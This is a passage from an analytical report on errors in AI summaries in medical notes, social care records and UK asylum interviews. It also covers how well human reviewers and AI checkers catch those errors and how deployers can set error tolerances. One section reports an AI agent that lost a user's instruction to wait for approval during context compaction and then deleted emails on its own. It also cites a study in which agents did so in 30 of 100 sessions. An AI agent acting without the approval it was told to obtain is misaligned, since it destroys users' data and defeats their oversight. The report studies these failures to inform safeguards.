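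AI could prevent some of the errors HSSIB found. Stanford's tool redrafted its summaries every night from the latest notes, so it might have picked up the bile-duct procedure. The British government is also trying a tool for discharge summaries in its AI Exemplars Programme (Parker, 2025, *Transcribing trust*). These tools may well produce better summaries than a rushed junior doctor who has never met the patient. But a discharge summary is safety-critical whoever drafts it, and its readers will usually have no other account of the hospital stay.

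### Copying and summarizing again

Doctors were spreading errors by copy and paste long before they had AI scribes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied daily notes from one American intensive care unit. Copied text made up 42% of junior doctors' notes in 2017 and 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

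One reviewer then checked the copied text in 173 of the 2022 notes against prescriptions, test results, scans and orders from the previous 24 hours. It contained 521 errors, and 149 of the notes (86%) had at least one. In one note, copied text said that doctors were stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, because the patient had improved, but the patient had since got worse and the doctors had restarted the drug.

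Only 58 of the 521 errors were of this kind, statements that had been true but were now out of date. They are the clearest evidence that copying spreads errors, and they were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text. Most of the others were omissions, which a doctor typing from scratch might also have made, and the reviewer did not check typed text to compare. Grattan and colleagues did not measure harm, but their figures show how easily text becomes separated from the person who can vouch for it. Nearly half of the notes contained passages by another author, and in 10% of them the whole physical examination came from somebody else's note. If an AI scribe wrote the copied passage, the doctor signing the new note may not know that.

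In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested the next step, in which a later summary repeats an earlier error. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions from a database that predates AI-written notes. For each admission, a language model reworded a passage from the notes, then made a second version that also mentioned, as a possibility, a diagnosis that was not in the record. Another model, Google's Gemma 4, summarized the hospital stay from each version.

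Liu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as spread only if it appeared in the summary of the altered record and was absent from the summary of the matching one. Let m be 1 if a summary mentions the diagnosis and 0 if it does not. For n pairs of records, the rate of spread is

π = (1/n) × Σ m(altered) × [1 − m(matching)].

The rate was 24.6% for diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% for those that rarely do, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The scores researchers normally use to judge summaries barely changed, so a provider relying on them would not have noticed the problem.

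In this test, the models presented the false "possible" diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of pairs. But even a possible diagnosis can lead to a scan or a change of drug. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs and judged that 14 of the inserted diagnoses were real errors, while the rest had some support in the record. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or different treatment.

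The experiment covered one round of summarizing, but a patient with a long illness may have many. The faulty note stays in the record, so each new summary may repeat it. If each summary had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating it, the chance that at least one of five would do so is 1 − 0.754⁵, or about 76%. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that ignores a remark once is likely to ignore it again.

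Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when accurate-looking AI summaries accumulate in a record. When these summaries made up half the text, the next summary scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the same amount of copied human text was added. The effect was consistent but modest, about half the normal variation between runs. Rewording the copied notes with a model made no difference, so the lower score came from something in the content of the AI summaries rather than their wording.

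Medical records keep the original notes beside their summaries, but AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, often continue from the summary alone. When an agent's history grows too long for its model to process, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. Her large inbox triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that Willison quotes. Goldman (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar task 100 times in *Lost in Context Compaction*. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so afterwards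 in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. Across their wider tests, only 17% of the instructions they inserted survived. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that 81% of instructions survived in real coding sessions, but the summaries lost 37% of instructions about what to leave alone and only 6% of those about what to build. In their own test runs, losses also compounded because each summary drew on an earlier one that had already dropped some of the rules. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of instructions by storing them in a list outside the summary.

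### Social care records and meetings

The reader of a social care record may be a judge, a manager or, decades later, the child it describes. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied AI note-taking in social care in 2025 and published its report, *Scribe and Prejudice?*, in February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools. They also spoke to council managers and experts from industry and universities. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation that summarized the report, the research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

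The most serious error came from a tool that drafts records from recorded conversations. It wrote that a person had shown signs of suicidal thinking, though nobody in the conversation had raised the subject. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the case in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The social worker removed the passage before the record went onto the council's system. If it had stayed, the next person to open the file might have treated the risk of suicide as established.

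Other errors were less dramatic. Some records contained the wrong names, and one included remarks about the weather or somebody's pets when it should have focused on parents whose arguments were distressing their child. Some used language about children that one social worker called "horrific". Even if every sentence in a record is accurate, the record can still give a court a poor idea of the child's life.

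None of the social workers said that errors had remained in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' work. Checking took them anywhere from about two minutes to so long that the tool saved them no time. Bruff concludes that AI errors are reaching care records but that it is hard to say how often.

Interviews cannot establish how often these errors occur. The 39 people interviewed could describe errors they remembered but not ones they missed, and nobody counted the records in which they found no errors. People with a striking story may also be more willing to talk. The case of the invented suicidal thoughts shows that the tools can make such a mistake and that a social worker can catch it, but not whether it happens in one record in a hundred or one in a million.

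Councils could have counted errors, but according to CASCAIDr they mostly measured hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and the length of waiting lists. Some also asked about staff wellbeing or the quality of records. The researchers found almost no systematic evidence on whether the tools changed the quality or fairness of decisions, or how people experienced their care. Bruff has some sympathy with the councils, since many bought the tools to cope with staff shortages and had to show that they saved time. Some had carried out thorough evaluations, and others wanted to but could not afford it.

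The people interviewed were just as divided about the stakes. Some saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main danger was forgetting to press record. Some councils banned the tools from statutory assessments, decisions about a person's mental capacity and work to protect people from abuse. Others allowed or encouraged them in statutory work if the social worker checked the result and the person concerned had agreed.

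Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, made a good case for the tools at the same webinar. In his council's pilot, the tool saved staff up to nine hours a week on average, and they felt that they were finally catching up with their case records. Morgan called the tool "a Dictaphone and a typist", which makes it sound clerical, but he also described a care record as the record of somebody's life, which the person may ask to read as an adult. Mistakes in it therefore matter, and the council's rules reflect this. Staff must edit and take responsibility for every note, and managers carry out extra quality checks. Parker, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, thinks that AI records may turn out as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better, but there is no evidence yet to settle this.

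Meeting minutes carry similar risks when people who were not there rely on them. Morgan's staff use the same tool to list the actions agreed in supervision sessions, where both people present can correct a mistake. But police, doctors and teachers may attend a child protection conference, and colleagues who were absent will later act on the minutes. Suppose the conference agreed to *consider* ending a child's protection plan, but the minutes record that it agreed to end it. A social worker who joins the case the next month could stop the visits. Some police forces have banned AI recording in such meetings because they doubt its accuracy.

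Errors may also arise before the summary, in the transcript. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. They used 2023 versions of the model, and Bruff says that transcription has become much more accurate in recent years. But the commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues audited in 2026 still filled inaudible passages with guesses.

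### Asylum interviews

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a language model to summarize interviews with people seeking asylum. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the official deciding the claim has to find the account of persecution in it and judge whether the account is credible. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes how the department tested the tool before introducing it.

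The pilot took place in two offices, which the department chose because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 officials used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In a second round in September and October, 45 used them and 15 did not. Across both rounds, officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. By their own records, officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49.

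In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot's other findings therefore apply only to summaries that had passed an expert check. Without that check, the rejected summaries would also have reached officials.

Of the 60 officials in the first round, 26 answered a survey. Going by the percentages in the evaluation, about 20 said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, about 11 thought it gave the right amount of information and about six were not fully confident in it. Only six people answered after the second round, and the department left their answers out.

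The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said that they lost much of the time they might have saved as a result. The lack of references also makes errors harder to correct, since an official who doubts the date of an arrest has to search the transcript for it, and may accept the summary's version if in a hurry.

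The pilot found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions made with and without the tool, upheld a similar proportion of each, and attributed none of the faults they found to the tool. This is some evidence against a large harmful effect. But the evaluation does not report how many decisions they checked, and even the full set of cases would have been too small to reveal a moderate effect. If reviewers had faulted 10% of the 95 decisions made without the tool and 16% of the 334 made with it, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Six extra faulty decisions in every hundred would affect thousands of people in a system that decides tens of thousands of claims.

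The evaluators also interviewed 11 officials, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decision. People are poor judges of such influence. For example, an official who never learns that a summary left out a threat against the applicant's brother cannot tell whether the omission affected the decision.

The department says the tool only helps officials prepare. Alex Norris, the responsible minister, called it "an aid to case working" in a parliamentary answer of 28 April 2026, titled *Asylum*. He said that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. If they do, most errors in a summary should be harmless, because the official will have seen the correct version. The time the tool saves makes it reasonable to ask whether they always do. Officials described the summary as a refresher, so some of the saving may come from not having to reread transcripts they already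 knew. The published evaluation does not report how much of each transcript they read, so it does not show whether some officials also skipped the first reading.

The campaigners Alsherif and Deen (2026) argue in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the summary shapes what an official sees, whoever signs the decision. They say officials do not have to check it against the transcript. That is compatible with Norris's answer, since an official can read every document without comparing the summary with any of them. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, which wants the government to suspend the tool and has published a legal opinion that it is probably unlawful.

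Accounts from 2026 differ on whether the tool was in use, mainly because its launch slipped. In January, the Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) said that full rollout was planned for that month. On 20 April, Norris told Parliament that the tool was one of two AI tools "in use in asylum casework currently", but also that it had "not yet been rolled out operationally". On 28 April, he said that it had gone into operation the day before, and Alsherif and Deen described it as fully rolled out in June.

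The live system may lack the pilot's most important safeguard, which was having specialists check each summary before use. When a member of Parliament asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials, Norris mentioned quality checks on interviews and decisions, and feedback arrangements that the department was still setting out, but not specialist checks of each summary. The quality checks do cover whether the official considered all the documents, which could expose an error after the decision.

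The applicant is often the only person who would know at once that a date or a relative's name in a summary was wrong. Yet Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office does not tell applicants it has used AI and gives them no chance to see or correct the summary. Outsiders cannot easily examine the evidence either. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, Britain's information regulator, ruled on 8 June that the department could withhold requested information about its evaluation of the pilots.

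## Whether human review catches the errors

The last premise of the low-stakes argument is that a person checks the summary before anyone relies on it. The MHRA and the Home Office both rely heavily on such checks. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on how trainee doctors should use AI scribes, points out that such checks work only if reviewers are good at spotting errors and actually do the review. It finds that the published evidence on scribes doesn't establish either condition. A case from London suggests that review may not be enough even when a competent person carries it out.

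### The London diabetes case

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. No doctor had ever told him he had the disease, and he decided the letter was an administrative mistake. The next day, at a routine blood test he had already booked, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. He confirmed that he wasn't diabetic, and they looked through his notes.

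The man asked for his full records and traced the diabetes to a summary marked as generated by Annie, an AI tool that Anima Health sells to help GP practices process incoming documents. The summary dated from around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention the tonsillitis. It falsely recorded chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and type 2 diabetes, with a set of drugs and doses. The document that Annie had supposedly summarized came from a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

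Matthew Noble, a doctor who answered for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". A medical summarizer, who condenses incoming letters for the record, had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The screening invitation presumably followed from the false entry. Noble stressed that the tool only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person has to review every document before filing it. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

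Noble's account is probably accurate, but it is less reassuring than he meant it to be. Few errors could be easier to notice than a hospital in Health City, and the reviewer did notice. The false diagnoses entered the record anyway, because noticing an error and removing it are separate steps. If d is the share of errors that reviewers notice, and s is the share of their corrections that they save properly, the share of errors that gets through is

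1 − d × s.

Staff who notice 90% of errors and save 98% of their corrections still let through almost 12% of the errors. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces summaries this inaccurate, since each bad draft is another chance for someone to slip. The patient still wanted the NHS to use AI, with "stringent oversight".

### What a reviewer can notice

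A reviewer can question a fabrication because it appears in the summary, and some are absurd enough to catch at a glance. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors who tried an AI scribe in Dutch report that it changed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, to "plantenzorg" (plant care), and nebivolol, a heart drug, to a remark that the patient was having no fun. They also caught a line telling a patient to continue chemotherapy, which is not advice a cardiologist gives.

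An omission leaves no text for the reviewing doctor to question, so the doctor can find it only by remembering the conversation or checking the recording or transcript. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, notes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

Distortions can be almost as hard to spot, because the altered sentence often reads naturally. In 2026 Healthwatch England collected errors that patients had found after their doctors missed them, and The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four. One patient's test result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe dropped "null", which led the patient to believe they had demyelination. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third summary left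 out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A fourth recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

A busy doctor would find nothing odd about the word "Prozac" in a medical note, but a patient knows whether they take it. In another case, a patient who worked in healthcare noticed a misdiagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo.

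These cases don't show how often review fails. Healthwatch received 44 stories through a survey that people chose to answer, and not all of them concerned errors. One person said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Errors that doctors caught before the patient saw the note would not appear in the survey.

### How long a full check takes

Fully checking a summary against its source uses up the reading time the summary was meant to save, such as the 23 minutes per transcript in the asylum pilot.

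An AI scribe saves the doctor writing, and the doctor, who was in the room, can check the draft from memory. But the NHS evaluation quoted by Hassey and Gooch found that scribes saved only two to three minutes per consultation. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The figures come from different settings, and the NHS figure presumably already allows for whatever checking the clinicians did. More thorough checking would reduce that saving.

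A ten-minute consultation at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of about 1,500 words. At 250 words a minute, a doctor would need about six minutes to read it, plus time to compare it with the AI-generated note.

Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026) reports a Dartmouth study's finding that AI-drafted replies to patients often create more editing work than they save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) says the study analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. Much of the editing of these replies may concern tone, so the result does not apply directly to summaries.

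Most deployers therefore get a partial check, which can still be useful if the reviewer knows where to look. In Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes, errors were concentrated in allergies, medicines, patients' identities and examinations that never took place. A doctor with thirty seconds to spare could check the drug names and delete any examination they did not carry out, but this would not recover a symptom the scribe had left out.

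### Experiments with planted errors

The direct way to test reviewers is to give them text with known errors and count how many they remove. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which aren't summaries but give the reviewer a similar task. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 messages with draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed the errors before the replies went out.

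*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the audit of three scribes, reports that doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which is some evidence against the view that omissions are especially hard for people to catch. Twenty doctors with four errors each had only 80 chances to catch one, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that a hurried reader can miss a factual error as easily as an omission.

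Reviewers in studies of summaries did better, but they also missed many errors. In *CARE* (2026), by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who reviewed medical summaries alongside the source document found about half of the omissions. Fox and colleagues cite the figure as 50.4% and regard it as an optimistic upper limit. They also cite a study in which twelve radiologists looked for words missing from reports. The radiologists found 62% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%, though the rest of each report contained clues to the missing words.

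Review can also work well. *For the record* found that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition is meant to reproduce every word, so most of its mistakes are wrong words on the page, while a summary can also be wrong by leaving something out.

Reviewers who trust an AI system are worse at catching its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI product had made. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it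 was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These radiologists were looking at images, and the suggestions were wrong more often than most doctors would tolerate. But receiving the ten correct suggestions was similar to a doctor's first weeks with a good scribe. If doctors trust a scribe more with each accurate draft, an improved scribe could make fewer errors while doctors catch a smaller share of them.

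*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how trust affects people checking text. The researchers asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 short AI answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation. The answers gave details such as a study's location or its main finding, and the researchers had deliberately made 30% of them wrong on average. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs most relevant to each answer, and a third saw an explanation by another AI.

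| Material for checking | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If c is the share of correct answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong answers they caught, then

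accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3w and acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w).

Subtracting one from the other gives w = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly in how many wrong answers they caught, which is what matters for a reviewer. People with an AI explanation accepted nearly every answer, so they were right about the correct ones but missed most of the wrong ones. They also trusted the AI that had written the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article.

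The explanations were slanted because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Fairer explanations would probably have done less harm. The participants were also paid volunteers with nothing at stake, and an archivist or a paralegal might have been more careful.

Time pressure is less well studied. The faster groups in this experiment had different material to read, so their speed doesn't show what happens when someone with the full source has to hurry. Few experiments have tested whether lawyers and caseworkers catch planted errors. They are probably not immune to effects that influence very experienced radiologists, but they could catch a larger or smaller share of errors than the doctors did.

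### Links to the source

A summary can link each statement to the passage behind it. The experiment by Irons and colleagues supports this approach, since people who saw relevant paragraphs were faster than those with the whole article and caught at least as many errors. The advantage seemed to shrink for answers that drew on several parts of the article. People with the full text were most accurate on those answers, but their lead over the group with three paragraphs was not statistically significant.

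Links to source documents help a reviewer check only what the summary contains. A reviewer can click on "type 2 diabetes" and find that no hospital letter supports it, but if the summary leaves out an allergy, there is no link to click. A reviewer who follows every link and finds every statement supported may become more confident in a summary that omits the most important fact.

To check an AI summary, people also have to follow its links, and they seldom do. The Pew Research Center studied the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when the page had no summary. The figures cover all kinds of searches, and someone looking up a film's running time has no need to read further. But for news, they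 suggest that very few readers would discover that a summary had misstated an article. A professional who has to sign a document has more reason to follow the links.

### Sign-off, patients and audits

Required sign-off is the most common safeguard and the one with the least evidence behind it. The London practice already required a person to review every document. A signature shows who accepted the text, and therefore whom to blame later, but not whether they compared it with anything. Editing statistics don't show this either, since a note that a doctor left unchanged may have been correct. A form with specific questions, such as whether the doctor had examined the patient, might work better than a single "approve" button, but this is a guess from the pattern of errors and needs testing.

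Patients who have access to the note can notice a missing symptom without a transcript because they remember what they said. The London patient and his nurse found the error in one appointment, after the practice had failed to remove it. But patients usually see the note after it has entered the record, and they cannot judge every technical detail. Some can't easily check it at all. One NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not realise there was a problem. A patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the AI notes on the NHS app did not match what they had meant to say, and that GPs were unaware of their needs.

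Patients must also know that there is an AI summary to check. Of the 2,795 people in Healthwatch's poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of an AI scribe being used, though in many cases there probably was none. Healthwatch wants services to tell people in advance and to name a contact for reporting errors. It also wants regulators to spell out how clinicians should check summaries. In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text, so patients don't see checking as mainly their own job.

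A sampling audit has a different purpose. It does nothing for a patient whose note falls outside the sample, but it can show whether review is working. The auditor needs to compare the source with both the draft and the version the doctor signed. Then

share of errors caught = 1 − (errors left in signed notes ÷ errors in drafts).

If 100 drafts contain 60 errors and the signed notes still contain 40, the doctors caught a third. The physicians in the Davis pilot, which Taylor describes, rated only the drafts, so their ratings don't measure how many errors remained in the signed notes. Few deployers count errors both before and after review, although many rely on review to catch them.

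### AI checkers

If people lack the time to compare a note with its source, a second AI model could do it. AI checkers are fairly good at verifying what a summary contains. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which the best checker, working from the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested whether such checkers also notice omissions. They corrected clinical notes to match the consultations, then made altered copies with one known error each. The main test used 293 copies with a fact removed, 202 with a statement added or changed, and 112 clean notes. A simple checker, asked whether the transcript supported everything in the note, flagged 84% of the notes with an added or changed statement. It flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the clean ones, so it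 was practically useless for detecting omissions.

Asking the checker to look for missing information as well did not solve the problem, because it then flagged 32% of the clean notes along with 40% of the notes with omissions. Neither asking eight times and combining the answers nor having software rewrite the instructions made much difference. Fox and colleagues also tested the checker that their company, Composo, uses commercially, whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". It flagged 16% of the notes with omissions and 12% of the clean ones.

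Their explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to examine, whereas an invented dose is there to compare with the transcript. They therefore broke the question into smaller ones:

1. One model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that matter medically, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how serious it would be to lose each remaining fact.
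3. A checker takes the facts one at a time and looks for each in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and only 2.7% of the clean ones. One model, given a single long instruction to follow a similar procedure and more computing time to reason, flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones. Among the notes missing a critical fact, the first method caught 40% and the second caught 59%. Both nearly always missed the omission when the fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. Such an omission may do less harm, but a doctor who reads only the allergy section could still miss an allergy mentioned under the patient's history.

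The size of the problem depends on the model. One of Google's Gemini models, asked simply to check accuracy and completeness without a list of facts, flagged 20% of omissions and 2% of clean notes. It flagged 91% of added or changed statements, so a gap remained between catching those and catching omissions. Newer models may narrow it further. The test is also limited because AI models built most of it from simulated consultations, and the physician who validated much of it was one of the researchers.

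Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found a similar gap outside medicine. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so using several checkers helps a lot. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could be numerous when several systems review the same text.

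Checking software can also direct a human reviewer's attention. In the trial by Bedi and colleagues, software marked possible omissions and fabrications for three clinicians. With its help, all three covered more of the true omissions and also highlighted more of them themselves. They independently highlighted about half of the omissions it flagged. The result is preliminary because the trial had only three reviewers and used test documents instead of live work.

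Fox and colleagues also tried their methods on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes. The method with a separate list of facts flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of the notes in which their earlier audit had found nothing wrong. If 154 of every 1,000 notes contain an omission, as in that audit, and the 22% applies to all the others, the method would flag about 80 of the 154 and about 190 other notes. Some of the 190 might have real gaps that the audit's criteria were too strict to include.

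Reviewing the warnings is manageable because each one names the missing fact. A doctor can check in seconds whether the note records an allergy, without rereading the transcript. But about 74 notes with an omission would have no warning, and a doctor who had come to rely on the checker might read those less carefully than before.

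## How a deployer can set an error tolerance

Reviewers miss some errors in AI summaries, so a deployer has to decide how many it can accept. An *error tolerance* is the rate and kind of error that a deployer accepts, stated before use. An organisation that never states one still sets one in effect when it approves some products and rejects others. Ontario's purchase of AI scribes is a well-documented example.

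### Ontario's unstated tolerance

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved AI scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists to buy. Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a vendor could earn 159 points for its presence in Ontario, including the location of its headquarters, and 53 for accepting the standard contract without changes. The accuracy of its medical notes was worth 20 points, or about 4% of the total.

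No criterion had a minimum score. A bidder with zero for accuracy could still score 510 points, and one with zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could score 407. The 20 approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, so they did not all rely on this. But a vendor could make up for poor notes with points for the location of its head office, so the rules effectively set no limit on errors.

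To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then judged the notes that the scribes produced, and they found problems with all 20 approved products:

- Nine scribes fabricated information. Some added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and the notes also included the statement "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses.
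- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These percentages are shares of products, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Every vendor used the same recordings, so one mumbled drug name could have caused errors in several scribes' notes. On the other hand, the vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor pointed out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times.

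Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed the findings in a Canadian Press story that CJME carried. He argued that the errors occurred only in testing, that practitioners always review the notes before making a decision, and that doctors using scribes were saving five to seven hours a week.

The errors came from tests rather than patients' records, but Supply Ontario later approved the products that had made them. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review each note, but they did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. Experiments also suggest that reviewers miss many errors. The time saving Crawford quoted is at least three times the 20 minutes a day that the Wisconsin trial found.

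A better defence is that the results are old. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that the scribes were tested before the province recommended them to doctors in 2024. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) summarizes a meeting where participants noted how quickly these tools change. The Ontario results can't be taken as the error rates of today's scribes, but newer models would not have fixed the scoring system.

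The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score for it. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, saying that its mandatory and technical criteria together were appropriate. It agreed to set minimum thresholds in future AI purchases, but said their purpose was to emphasize security and privacy and did not mention accuracy.

The minimum is the more important of the two changes. Even if accuracy had counted for 100 of the 530 points, a bidder that scored zero on it could still have scored 430 and passed. Weighting alone would have excluded that bidder only if accuracy had been worth more than 159 points.

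In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, argue that the most significant finding was the agency's reliance on what vendors said about themselves. They think the coverage focused on the wrong problem. They were writing mainly about security and privacy, but the point also applies to accuracy, because a limit on errors is useless if the only evidence that a product meets it comes from its vendor.

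### A break-even error rate

A deployer can work out a rough limit from five quantities:

- B is the value of the time that one summary saves, before anyone checks it.
- C is the cost of checking it.
- p is the chance that the draft contains a consequential error.
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches that error.
- L is the average loss when the reviewer does not.

Each summary saves B − C. It also does an average of p × (1 − d) × L in harm, since an error has to occur and get past the reviewer before it costs anything. Using the tool therefore pays only if

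p ≤ (B − C) / ((1 − d) × L).

Suppose a summary saves £3 of a doctor's time and costs £1 to check, for a net saving of £2, and an undetected error costs £2,000 on average. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the summaries break even at an error rate of 2 / (0.1 × 2,000), or 1%. If reviewers catch half, the break-even rate falls to 2 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 0.2%. A hospital with the weaker review therefore needs software with one-fifth the error rate.

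Doctors in the planted-error experiment on patients' messages caught only about a quarter to a third of errors. If reviewers caught 30% of errors, the limit in this example would be about 0.14%.

Careful checking takes longer, so c and d usually rise together. If the hospital spends £2 a note instead of £1, and this raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 90%, the saving halves but the limit on the error rate rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. If checking cost £3, it would use up the whole saving, and the hospital would lose money at any error rate above zero.

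Doctors in the Wisconsin trial were already checking their notes to some extent, so the trial's saving of 20 minutes a day is closer to B − C than to B. Subtracting the cost of that checking again would count it twice. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, the saving is about a minute a note, which would be worth the £2 in the example if a minute of the doctor's time costs £2.

### Rare, very large losses

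L is the hardest quantity to estimate because a few disasters can account for most of it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 undetected errors, 999 each lead to a wasted appointment or a repeated test costing £200. The other permanently injures a patient, and care and compensation cost £1.8 million. The average loss is about £2,000, and 90% of it comes from that one injury.

A hospital that ran a pilot and followed up 100 undetected errors would have about a 90% chance of seeing only errors that cost £200. If it did, it would set L at £200 instead of £2,000 and, with reviewers who catch 90% of errors, accept an error rate of 10% instead of 1%. Nothing in its data would look wrong, so deployers can't estimate L from their own experience alone. They also need to ask what the worst error could do, and to look at legal claims and safety investigations from elsewhere, such as the cases of pancreatitis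 and missed insulin that England's safety investigators described.

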